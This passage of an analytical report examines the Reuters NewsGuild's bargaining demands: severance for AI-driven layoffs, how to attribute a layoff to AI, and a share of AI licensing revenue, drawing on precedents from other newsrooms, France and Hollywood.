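| Ban on AI layoffs | The job, unless the company has another reason to cut it | Yes |
| Advance notice | Time to look for work, or for the union to bargain | Not if it covers every layoff or every new tool |
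| Retraining | Skills for a different job | Usually not |
| Guaranteed staffing level | A desk that stays the same size, though not necessarily with the same people | No |

### What the Reuters Guild has asked for

The NewsGuild says Reuters management is refusing "reasonable compensation" for people whose jobs AI may eliminate. Neither side has published an amount, a formula or a counteroffer. Reuters may have refused to pay anything extra or offered a sum the union considered too small.

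The demand for compensation is weaker than the protection the same local won at Time. Its May 2026 contract there bans layoffs due to AI, according to the NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY–represented journalists at TIME win new contract* (2026). The union's public list of demands at Reuters includes no such ban, and asking for compensation implies accepting that the company may eliminate some jobs because of AI. The union may have proposed a ban earlier in the talks and dropped it.

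ProPublica's management would not guarantee that jobs would be safe from AI, but in February 2026 it proposed larger severance packages in the "unlikely event" of AI layoffs, according to WTOP News' *Growing more complex by the day* (2026).

### What other newsrooms have agreed to

ABC News agreed in January 2025 not to lay off current employees because of generative AI, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights*. The Writers Guild of America East's *WGA East Members at ABC News Ratify New Contract* (2025) describes that promise without mentioning AI, so it sounds like a ban on all layoffs. Full-time temporary staff are only entitled to three weeks' notice if AI reduces their shifts, according to TheWrap's *ABC News Writers Ratify WGA East Contract That Includes AI Protections*.

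A ban on replacing employees with AI still lets the employer cut jobs for other reasons. The nonprofit newsroom CalMatters agreed to such a ban, then announced layoffs affecting seven union members days after they ratified the contract, according to NewsGuild's *A hard-fought first contract victory at Calmatters, followed by layoffs*. The layoffs were probably due to a lack of money, since savings that the union suggested spared up to five more people. The ban at Ziff Davis covers only layoffs "as a result of the implementation of Generative AI technology", as quoted in CWA's *Case study Ziff Davis AI bargaining* (2026). In February 2026, the company's journalists passed a vote of no confidence in an executive after multiple rounds of layoffs.

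Other contracts require higher severance for AI layoffs. Under a 2025 contract, CBS News must pay current staff 1.5 times their normal severance if it lays them off because of generative AI, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Members at CBS News Ratify New Union Contract* (2025). Because this protection is limited to current staff, it covers fewer people each year as they leave. The streaming channel CBS News 24/7 agreed to the same multiplier in April 2026, along with two weeks' notice of any layoff and no cap on severance, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGA East Members at CBS News 24/7 Ratify Third Union Contract* (2026).

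The Texas Tribune promised not to replace its journalists with AI, while other union members there get eight extra weeks of severance if they lose their jobs to AI, according to Hoodline's *Austin-Based Tribune Staff Score Big With AI Shields And Fat Raises* (2026). New York magazine's tentative 2025 deal barred layoffs caused solely by AI and added four weeks' severance for layoffs partly caused by AI, according to Nieman Lab (2025).

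How much these formulas pay depends heavily on length of service. Suppose two journalists each earn $104,000 a year, or $2,000 a week, and ordinary severance is three weeks' pay per year worked. CNN offered that rate in its late 2026 buyouts, according to an employee quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *CNN employees accept buyout offers after close of merger* (2026).

| Extra pay for an AI layoff | After 2 years | After 20 years |
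|---|---|---|
| Four weeks, as at New York magazine | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Eight weeks, as for the Texas Tribune's non-journalists | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Half of ordinary severance, as at CBS News | $6,000 | $60,000 |

Recent hires benefit more from a flat payment, and veterans benefit more from a multiplier. A cap on ordinary severance would reduce the veterans' advantage. With a 30-week cap, the multiplier would add $30,000 after 20 years instead of $60,000. A minimum helps newer staff. TheWrap's *WGAE Members at CBS News Digital Ratify First Union Contract* describes an eight-week minimum at CBS News Digital, and with that minimum the multiplier would add at least four weeks.

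### The MS NOW dispute

The cable news network MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, came close to a strike in December 2026 over some of the same issues. Its union, the Writers Guild of America East, represents about 300 people there, roughly as many as the Reuters Guild. According to Common Dreams (2026), the union wanted raises that kept up with inflation and safeguards against AI-driven layoffs, and more than 84% of its members had signed a strike pledge. Their contract was due to expire on 3 December.

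The day before the deadline, Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said MS NOW's owner, Versant, had refused to protect its staff from AI-driven layoffs. Rebecca Kutler, the network's president, had already told staff that management's proposals included AI protections, according to TheWrap's *MS NOW Boss Rebecca Kutler Pushes Back on WGA Claims*. Both statements could be true if management had offered, for example, notice of new tools but no promise about layoffs. Management also offered raises of 3% a year and said the union wanted 5% in each of the first two years and 4.5% in the third.

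TheWrap's *MS NOW Reaches Agreement With WGA, Averting Potential Strike* reported that MS NOW and the WGA reached a tentative four-year agreement shortly before midnight on 3 December, without a walkout. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *MS Now Reaches Last-minute Labor Deal, Avoiding Potential Strike* (2026) reported that the terms were still unpublished the next day and that members had yet to ratify them. The union may have won protection against AI layoffs or given it up for higher pay.

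The expiry date gave both sides at MS NOW a reason to settle that night. The Reuters contract expired almost a year ago, so the Guild would have to create a deadline by setting a strike date.

### When AI is the cause

Few layoffs have a single cause. A publisher may lose a large customer and buy new software in the same quarter, then close a desk. Courts often decide what caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened anyway. For a layoff, the question is whether the employee would have kept the job without the software. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and the company holds the best evidence, such as draft budgets and emails about the tool.

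Suppose a desk of 12 copy editors loses two people a year to retirement and other jobs, and Reuters leaves the vacancies open because software now catches routine errors. After three years the desk has six editors. AI has eliminated half the jobs, but Reuters has laid nobody off, so it owes no displacement pay and has not broken a ban on AI layoffs. The remaining editors may have more work, the people Reuters would otherwise have hired do not get those jobs, and the union loses members.

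The Ziff Davis union pushed for a rule against using AI to fill vacancies, according to MediaPost's *Fair AI*. The clause that CWA quotes does not include such a rule. Even a lifetime job guarantee does not stop a trade from shrinking. In 1974 New York's newspaper printers won such a guarantee from The New York Times and the Daily News in exchange for letting the papers automate typesetting. The printers kept their jobs, but the papers did not have to replace those who retired.

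A clause about layoffs would probably not apply to buyouts, because an employee who accepts a buyout leaves voluntarily. The clause could still raise what buyouts pay, since few people would volunteer to leave for less than they could expect from a layoff.

The AP offered buyouts in April 2026, apparently for mixed reasons. Its newspaper revenue had fallen 25% in four years, and a large newspaper publisher wanted to end its contract early, according to Fortune's *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation* (2026). The Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* reports that the agency was also turning toward AI and video, and that its union said more than 120 people had received offers. The lost revenue could explain the cuts on its own, but AI may have affected which jobs the AP thought it could do without.

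When a company cuts its budget, AI can affect who is laid off without changing how many people are. Suppose Reuters must save $520,000 and lays off five people who earn $104,000 each. It chooses five who write up company results, because software can draft most of those stories, and keeps five investigative reporters. Reuters can say it would have cut five jobs even without AI, but each of the five can answer that they would have kept their own job. Because the compensation goes to individuals, it makes more sense to ask whether each person would have lost their job without AI than whether the total number of cuts would have been different.

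Moving work abroad can hide AI's effect on jobs altogether. In November 2026 the AP told its American union that it would eliminate eight photo editing jobs and hire people in India to do the work, according to TheWrap's *AP News Labor Group Blasts Agency's Photo Layoffs in Move to India*. The union is seeking arbitration, and the AP says it follows the contract. Neither side has publicly blamed AI. But if software took over the photo editing in India two years later, the American editors would have lost their jobs to people abroad, and the editors in India who lost theirs to AI would not be covered by the American contract. The same could happen if Reuters moved work to its Bangalore newsroom, even if it had no plan to automate that work at the time.

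AI can also eliminate jobs without taking over the work. If readers get their news from chatbots, a publisher may lose advertising and lay off reporters. A clause about layoffs "due to AI" might cover those job losses. The Ziff Davis wording probably would not, because "implementation" suggests the company's own use of the technology.

### Ways to write the clause

A contract can make it easier to attribute layoffs to AI by presuming that AI was the cause in certain circumstances. For example, Reuters might owe displacement pay if software took over at least a third of an employee's work within 12 months before or after the layoff, unless the company could show that it would have cut the job anyway. The burden of proof would then fall on the company, which has the relevant budgets and emails.

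The threshold matters because the program in which Reuters journalists write already has AI built into it. If any use of AI triggered the presumption, almost every layoff would qualify. A threshold of a third avoids this, but someone has to measure how the employee spent the working week. Reuters could avoid the presumption by waiting until the 13th month to introduce the software. That would rarely be worthwhile unless colleagues could absorb the work, since the company would go a year without either the employee or the tool.

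The table applies this presumption and four alternatives to the three kinds of job loss.

| Rule | Vacancies left open | Budget cut, with software taking over part of the work | Work moved abroad, automated two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only if AI is the sole cause | No pay | No pay | No pay |
| Pay if AI is part of the cause | No pay | Pay, if the employee can prove it | Probably no pay |
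| Presume AI is the cause for 12 months | No pay | Pay, unless the company disproves it | No pay |
| Higher severance after every layoff | No pay | Pay | Pay |
| Guaranteed staffing level in the U.S. | Company must hire | No cut below the guaranteed level | No cut below the guaranteed level |

If Reuters had to pay compensation for any union work it moved outside the unit, whether to software, managers or staff abroad, the photo editors would be covered and no one would need to predict the next step. This would also cost more and restrict the company more than a clause about AI alone.

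In September 2026, the Writers Guild won a five-year pause on layoffs at CBS by settling a lawsuit against the merger of CBS's parent company, according to *WGA Settles Paramount Merger Lawsuit for 5-Year CBS Layoff Pause* (Fuster, 2026). The settlement avoided the question of whether AI caused a layoff. The AI severance clause will matter little to employees covered by the pause until the pause ends. The Reuters Guild has no merger to challenge, so it would have to win a similar promise through bargaining.

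Under a grievance procedure like Politico's, a case could also take more than five months to reach a hearing, and a laid-off journalist needs money sooner. Reuters could pay ordinary severance immediately and add the AI supplement if the union won the case.

### The Reuters job cuts of late 2025

Layoffs and buyouts removed around ten veteran and senior editors in New York and Washington. The Baron describes them as part of a long-term trend toward replacing experienced staff with more junior and cheaper people. No public evidence links the cuts to AI. Two veteran editors on the London desk also left around that time, and colleagues knew of no plans to replace them.

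Reuters' software does some of the checking that desk editors do, so staff have reason to ask whether it played a part. But if a junior editor took over each job, Reuters eliminated no jobs and displacement pay would not apply. That would be less clear if the junior editors could do the work only because software caught mistakes that a veteran would have caught.

The total number of Reuters journalists did not fall over the year, so AI probably did not replace many people in that period. The total is weak evidence about the American desks, because ten new hires in another country would have kept it the same. Better evidence, which Reuters could provide, would be the number of stories each editor handled before and after the cuts, and the tasks that software had taken over by then. Even if that evidence suggested that AI caused the cuts, people who took buyouts might not qualify for displacement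 pay, and nor would any senior editors outside the bargaining unit.

### AI and newsroom employment

AI does not seem to have replaced many journalists by early 2026. In the Reuters Institute's survey for its annual predictions report, around two-thirds of media managers said they had not cut any jobs because of AI. The institute also interviewed union representatives in the United States, Greece and the Philippines, and none reported that AI had replaced a member. The union representatives' answer is more persuasive, because they have good reason to publicize such cuts, while managers might be reluctant to admit them.

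Neither source counts jobs that employers never advertised, where the effect would probably appear first. The evidence is also several months old, and AI tools have improved quickly since.

Many of the job cuts in 2026 have plausible explanations other than AI. CNN's buyouts followed a merger that left its new owner, Skydance, with $80 billion of debt and a plan to cut more than $6 billion in expenses. Some newsrooms are still hiring, and MS NOW says it filled more than 200 roles in a year.

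AI could still replace some staff. Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at Fortune, has used it to produce more than 600 stories. A publisher could use that productivity to publish more, as the British local news company Newsquest is trying to do, or to publish the same amount with fewer people. No one can predict from a staff count which option Reuters will choose over a three-year contract.

### Who should bear the cost

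Displacement pay works partly as insurance. A journalist can't easily buy private insurance against losing a job to AI, and Reuters, which chooses the tools, has far more control over the risk. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs at struggling companies had long-term earnings losses averaging 25% a year. For someone on $104,000, that would be $26,000 a year, so a $60,000 supplement would cover a little over two years of that loss. Those workers lost their jobs in the 1980s, many of them in manufacturing, so the figure for journalists may be quite different.

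Reuters expects its journalists to explore new AI tools. A reporter who finds a way to automate half of a colleague's work has a reason to keep quiet if the colleague might be laid off without extra compensation. Offering that compensation would weaken the reason, although most people would still prefer to keep their jobs.

A payment would also make the company consider some of the employee's losses from a layoff. Suppose software replaces a journalist with 20 years' service who earns $104,000. If the software costs almost nothing to run, Reuters recovers the extra $60,000 in displacement pay in about seven months and will probably go ahead. If the software costs $80,000 a year, Reuters saves only $24,000 a year and needs two and a half years to recover the payment. Displacement pay therefore mainly discourages replacements that save little. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo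 call such tools "so-so technologies" because they displace people without raising productivity much.

Publishers' wish for flexibility is a serious objection to a staffing guarantee but a weak one to severance, because management can still cut jobs if it compensates the people who lose them. If AI layoffs are unlikely, promising severance should also cost little.

Reuters could answer that nobody knows how unlikely AI layoffs are. If AI eliminated 60 of the unit's 300 jobs, and those employees averaged ten years' service and $104,000 in pay, the CBS formula would add $1.8 million to their severance. Reuters could afford this because it would save about $6.2 million a year in salaries, before the cost of the software. An annual limit on the total supplement could contain the cost of larger layoffs, but people who lost their jobs late in the year might then get less.

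A multiplier may also encourage Reuters to lay off recent hires, whose supplement is small, or to attribute a layoff to the budget rather than to AI. Reuters might also dismiss someone for poor performance instead, a label the union has accused it of misusing before. Requiring just cause for dismissals would limit this last risk.

Paying more for one kind of layoff can also seem unfair. A photographer whose bureau closes still has to pay rent, just like a copy editor replaced by software. The best argument for treating them differently is that automation saves the company money, some of which it can share, while a bureau may close because the company can no longer afford it. That argument is weaker at a company as profitable as Thomson Reuters, which may close a bureau simply to earn more.

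Giving everyone who is laid off the higher rate would remove the unfairness and the need to prove what caused a layoff. But if AI caused two of ten similar layoffs, paying all ten people the higher rate would cost Reuters five times as much as paying it only to those two, and the union would probably have to accept a smaller raise in return.

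## A share of the money from licensing journalism to AI companies

AI companies pay Reuters to use its journalism, and the union wants its members to receive part of that money. Thomson Reuters has disclosed about $83 million in such one-off payments since late 2023. A share is harder for the union to argue for than a bigger raise, because its members don't own the stories and colleagues abroad wrote many of them.

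### What an AI company buys

A news archive is useful to AI developers mainly for training. They train a language model by having it predict the next word in a huge amount of text and adjusting it when it is wrong. Decades of edited stories are a good source of language and facts. After training, the model can work without the archive.

A chatbot asked about this morning's interest-rate decision has to find a story published after its training ended, then summarize it or link to it. The AI company needs access to live news for as long as it offers current news, so recurring fees make more sense than the one-off payments that suit archives. A single deal can cover both archives and live news.

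Thomson Reuters' chief executive, Steve Hasker, told a London conference in 2026 that Reuters licenses its archive text to AI companies, but not its live feed, pictures, video or audio (Tobitt, *Thomson Reuters boss says AI licensing deals only involve archive text*). He said the company seeks the highest price and keeps the deals short. Short deals let Reuters ask for more at each renewal, but the income can also stop sooner.

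### The known deals

- Late 2023: Reuters licenses its archive for training AI tools, according to TheWrap's *Thomson Reuters Credits AI Deals for Q4 Revenue Boost*. The company does not name the buyers.
- By March 2024: Reuters has signed "a number" of deals, again with unnamed companies.
- October 2024: Microsoft's Copilot assistant begins using Reuters and other publishers for a daily news summary read by an AI voice.
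- October 2024: Meta signs a multi-year deal that lets its chatbot answer questions about current events with summaries of Reuters stories and links to them. Neither side discloses the price, or whether Meta may also train its models on the stories.
- Third quarter of 2026: Reuters receives about $19 million in one-off payments. Thomson Reuters does not name the buyers, so these could be new deals or renewals.

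The Meta and Microsoft products use current news, which seems to conflict with Hasker's description. Hasker may have meant that no AI company receives the entire feed. Tobitt asked Reuters to explain the difference, and a spokesperson said the company does not comment on commercial agreements.

Some AI companies seem to use Reuters stories without paying. Hasker said he confronted the head of a leading AI company, who denied copying Reuters' news. Hasker then asked that company's chatbot about a Russian missile attack on Ukraine and got what was effectively a whole Reuters article. The executive called it a one-off, but a question about India and Pakistan produced the same result.

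The price of a license depends partly on whether AI companies legally need one. Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw. In 2025 an American judge ruled that a competitor's use of Westlaw material to train an AI tool was not fair use, the copyright exception that allows some copying without permission. If other courts allowed such training, developers would have less reason to pay for the Reuters archive, and the journalists would have less licensing income to share.

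### How much the deals have brought in

| Year | One-off AI licensing revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $18 million | Full-year figure |
| 2024 | $34 million | Full-year figure, including $25 million in the first quarter |
| 2025 | At least $12 million | About $7 million in the third quarter plus $5 million in the fourth |
| 2026, to September | At least $19 million | Approximate third-quarter figure |

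Thomson Reuters (2025) gave investors the figures for 2023 and 2024. The two quarterly figures for 2025 come from later earnings calls (Thomson Reuters; Thomson Reuters, 2026). The latest figure comes from Media News' *Przychody agencji Reuters wzrosły o 12 proc., głównie dzięki licencjom AI* (2026), a Polish report on the November call.

These figures leave out recurring payments. If Meta pays Reuters an annual fee, the company probably counts it as recurring revenue, and its total AI income is higher than the table shows. The table also excludes $3 million that other Thomson Reuters businesses paid for Reuters content in early 2026, which Thomson Reuters (2026) reported separately.

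The income is irregular. Almost three-quarters of the 2024 total came in one quarter, and the company's forecast for the second quarter of 2026 included no new content licensing deals. Still, the $19 million was about 8% of the news division's revenue from July to September 2026, and The Business Times' *Thomson Reuters posts higher Q3 revenue, lifts 2026 forecast* (2026) also attributed that quarter's growth to AI licensing.

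Most of the money seems to become profit, because Reuters has already paid for the reporting and supplying another copy of the archive costs little. Mike Eastwood, then the finance chief, said on an August 2025 earnings call that one-off AI revenue had "significantly high profitability" (Thomson Reuters, 2025).

Results for early 2025 allow a rough estimate of how much of Reuters's licensing revenue was profit. Reuters did not repeat the previous year's $25 million in licensing, and its operating profit before depreciation fell from $60 million to $39 million, according to *Reuters News reports first quarter revenue, earnings drop* (Roush, 2025). If nothing else had changed, $21 million of the $25 million, or 84%, would have been profit. Other income and costs did change, so the true share could be higher or lower.

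### What the union wants, and what it might pay

The NewsGuild says management refuses to give the journalists "a cut of its profits from AI licensing revenue derived from their work". The union has not published a percentage or a formula, and Reuters has not publicly explained its refusal.

The table uses the $34 million from 2024, the latest full-year figure. The percentages are illustrations, not proposals from either side. The last column assumes Reuters has about 2,600 journalists worldwide.

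| Share of revenue | Total | Each of 300 Guild members | Each of 2,600 journalists worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.7 million | $5,670 | $650 |
| 10% | $3.4 million | $11,330 | $1,310 |
| 25% | $8.5 million | $28,330 | $3,270 |

The amounts for Guild members alone are probably too high, because they assume that all the income comes from the work of about a ninth of the journalists. If Reuters attributed income to its American staff in proportion to their number, about $3.9 million of the $34 million would come from their work. A 10% share of that would give each member $1,310, the same as if Reuters journalists worldwide split 10% of the full $34 million. The union could argue for more by saying that American news is worth more to American AI companies.

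For someone who earns $100,000, $1,310 is slightly more than the 1% general raise that management was offering around May. But a raise continues every year, while this payment would vary with the licensing deals. Ten percent of the $12 million disclosed for 2025 would have been about $460 per person. Unless AI licensing grows considerably, the demand is worth much less than a better raise.

The payment would also depend on whether the share is of revenue or profit. The union asks for a cut of profits, while TheWrap describes the demand as a share of revenue. On the $19 million from the third quarter of 2026, profit would be about $16 million if the 84% estimate holds. Reuters could instead deduct part of the cost of reporters, bureaus and offices from the licensing revenue. At the news division's overall margin of 24.3% that quarter, the profit would be $4.6 million. A 10% share split among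 300 people would then be about $1,540 each instead of $5,320.

### Who owns the stories

Under American copyright law, a story that an employee writes as part of the job is a "work made for hire". The employer is legally its author and owns the copyright unless both sides have signed a written agreement that says otherwise. Without such an agreement, a Reuters reporter can neither stop the company from licensing a story nor sue for part of the fee.

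Freelancers start from a stronger position because they own their work until they sign it away. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that publishers had infringed freelancers' copyrights by putting their articles in electronic databases without permission. Publishers responded by requiring freelancers to sign over electronic rights to get assignments, so the ruling did little for later contributors.

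The employer may sell the stories because it owns them, but that ownership doesn't determine how the two sides should divide the money. Unionized autoworkers at General Motors don't own the cars they build, yet under their contract the company pays them about $1,000 each for every $1 billion of its North American operating profit. The Guild can bargain for a similar payment without claiming any copyright.

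The union can probably also strike for a share of the licensing money. Such a share would be a form of pay, and employers must bargain over pay. In *Richfield Oil v. NLRB* (1956), a federal appeals court applied that duty even to a plan for employees to buy company stock. A demand to choose which AI companies may license the archive would be riskier, because the labor board might consider that a business decision.

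### The argument for a share

The union's public argument for a share is only the phrase "derived from their work". A fuller version might have four premises:

1. Reuters journalists made the work that AI companies pay to use.
2. AI companies put it to a new use that the journalists' salaries did not cover.
3. That use may compete with the journalists.
4. An employer that sells people's work for a new use that may harm them owes them more than their salaries.

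If all four are true, Reuters owes its journalists a share of the income.

The first premise is true of Reuters journalists as a group, but many of those who built the archive have retired or died. If current staff received equal shares, someone hired last month would be paid for stories from 1998. Photographers, who belong to the Guild, would also receive a share, although Hasker says the deals exclude pictures.

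The second premise is weaker at a news agency than at a newspaper. Reuters has always sold the same story to many customers, and its journalists' salaries have covered those sales. The company could say an AI developer is one more customer. The union could answer that a newspaper buys a story to publish it, while a developer uses it to build software that can write. A reporter who joined in 2015 could hardly have considered that use when agreeing to a salary, but one who joined in 2025 could have.

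Whether AI competes with Reuters journalists depends partly on what Reuters sells AI companies. A model trained on old stories cannot attend a press conference, but it may help with drafting and copy editing, which Guild members do. A chatbot that answers from live news may draw readers away from the newspapers and websites that buy Reuters stories. *US news giants grow revenue despite AI-driven turmoil* (Ponsford, August 2025) described the loss of readers arriving from Google, which increasingly showed AI answers above links to articles, as publishers' biggest current threat from AI. If publishers lost so much income that they cancelled their Reuters subscriptions, Reuters might cut staff.

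Refusing to license might not prevent that harm, because an AI company could buy from another agency or copy the stories anyway, as Hasker says some do. Reuters could fairly argue that its journalists are better off if the company at least gets paid.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Reuters pays salaries whether or not the stories sell and does not ask for money back after a bad year, so it can argue that it should keep the gains because it takes the losses. Possible harm is also a better argument for AI displacement pay than for a bonus that everyone receives.

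The union does not need the fourth premise, though. It can argue that its members helped create a new source of income with little extra cost, and that they may bargain for part of it as they would for part of any other profit. This argument is enough to justify the demand, though it doesn't show that Reuters owes them anything.

### Whether the money already goes to journalism

Hasker says Reuters seeks high prices because it wants "to fund the next generation of journalists". On this view, a payment to current staff would leave less for hiring reporters and expensive investigations. If staff had received the illustrative 10%, Reuters would have kept $30.6 million of its $34 million in 2024 licensing income.

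The union could cite the 2026 results in reply. In the third quarter, one-off AI revenue rose by about $12 million from a year earlier, and the news division's operating profit before depreciation rose by $14 million, to $56 million. The company linked its higher profit margin to one-off revenue, according to Media News. At least in that quarter, the extra money seems to have gone mostly into profit rather than a larger newsroom budget.

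One quarter is not enough to show what Thomson Reuters will do with the money later. Hiring permanent staff with income that may not return next year would also be unwise. The licensing income may even have prevented newsroom cuts. The company could support this claim by committing part of the income to reporting jobs, a commitment the union could check.

### Precedents in Europe

The best precedent for the Reuters demand is in France, where a 2019 law gave press publishers a "neighboring right", similar to copyright, that lets them charge online platforms for reusing their articles. The law entitles journalists to an "appropriate and fair" share of that income, which publishers and their staff set by agreement. If they cannot agree, either side can take the dispute to a commission.

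Le Monde agreed to give its journalists 25% of its neighboring-rights income and has applied the same share to its income from AI licensing. Germany's version of the law entitles authors to at least a third of a press publisher's neighboring-rights income. A publisher can therefore give up a substantial part of such income and still find licensing worthwhile.

They are weaker evidence of what Reuters might accept. French journalists already have a legal right to a share of the income, while the Guild has to negotiate both whether journalists get a share and how large it is. Le Monde also shares the income with the whole newsroom that produced its journalism. The equivalent at Reuters would be to divide 25% of the income among its journalists worldwide. On the 2024 figures, each would get about $3,270, compared with $28,330 if the money went only to the American journalists.

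AFP is more like Reuters because it is also a global agency. In 2022 it agreed with its unions to pay each journalist a flat sum of a few hundred euros a year from neighboring-rights income. A flat sum avoids arguments over whose stories the platforms used, and the agency knows the cost in advance. But if the income grows, the journalists get no more unless they negotiate a new amount.

### Precedents in the United States

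American newsroom unions have made more progress on other AI demands than on revenue sharing. Only 57 of the NewsGuild's 283 American newsroom contracts mentioned AI in February 2026, according to WTOP News. The number had risen by July, but no well-known American newsroom contract gives staff a fixed percentage of AI licensing revenue. Journalists at The New York Times are also seeking a share, and a deal there would give the Guild a much closer precedent than Le Monde's.

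Film and television offer an older example. Studios pay writers, actors and directors residuals when they reuse their work, such as by licensing a film to a television channel. Studios usually own the copyright as employers, just as Reuters does, so residuals directly counter the claim that an employer's ownership rules out sharing the income. The writers of a feature film typically divide 1.2% of what the studio receives for licensing it to television. On Reuters' 2024 licensing income, 1.2% would be $408,000, or $1,360 for each Guild member.

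A film license is easier to divide than an AI license because it covers one title with a few credited writers. An AI company licenses an archive of millions of stories, and training combines them so thoroughly that nobody can reliably say how much one story contributed. When chatbots cite their sources, each story's citations can be counted, but paying by citation would favor reporters who cover popular subjects and could overlook editors and anyone whose tip led to the story.

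Hollywood actors faced a similar archive problem in 1960, when they struck over payments for films shown on television. They won residuals for films made from that year on, and gave up their claims on older films in return for $2.25 million toward a pension and health plan. Reuters and the Guild could similarly agree on one payment for the existing archive and a continuing share for stories published under the new contract.

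Musicians found a way to share income without tracing it to individuals. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped making records, partly because radio stations and jukeboxes were using them in place of live bands. The record companies eventually agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a fund that hired musicians for free public concerts. The money helped musicians who had lost work to recordings, whether or not they had played on any. At Reuters, a similar fund could pay for retraining or for the extra severance the union wants for employees laid off because of AI.

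### What a clause would have to define

A share of revenue would be easier to check than a share of profits. The humorist Art Buchwald was entitled to part of the net profits from *Coming to America*, one of the most successful films of 1988, but Paramount calculated that there were none. In 1990, a court rejected parts of Paramount's formula as unfair. Residuals for films shown on television avoid this problem because they depend on what the studio receives.

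Thomson Reuters chose a royalty based on revenue when it licensed its own content. In 2026 it sold 51% of its print business to the investment firm KKR. The new joint venture will pay Thomson Reuters a royalty of 20% of its professional revenue, according to the *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). This does not entitle the journalists to 20%, since they do not own the content that would be licensed, but the company would find it hard to argue that a revenue-based royalty is unworkable.

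The clause would also have to cover the company's own use of Reuters stories. Thomson Reuters has built an AI model called Thomson, and Hasker named Reuters among the sources of training material that give the company an advantage. Thomson Reuters could use the archive in its own AI products without owing the journalists anything if the share covered only payments from other companies. Even if the share covered internal payments too, the company could keep them low, because no outside buyer sets the price when one division supplies another.

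Deals that include several products raise a similar problem. If an AI company paid $10 million for Reuters' archive and also gave Thomson Reuters a $5 million discount on software, the journalists' share would be a third smaller under a contract that counted only the cash. A clause could count discounts at their market value, but the union would need to know about them.

Reuters keeps its agreements confidential, so the union could not check the payments from public information. The two sides could let an independent accountant inspect the deals and report only the total owed. A fixed annual payment would avoid the inspection. It could increase once disclosed AI revenue passed, say, $20 million, so the journalists would get part of the gain in a good year and Reuters would not have to reveal what any one customer paid.
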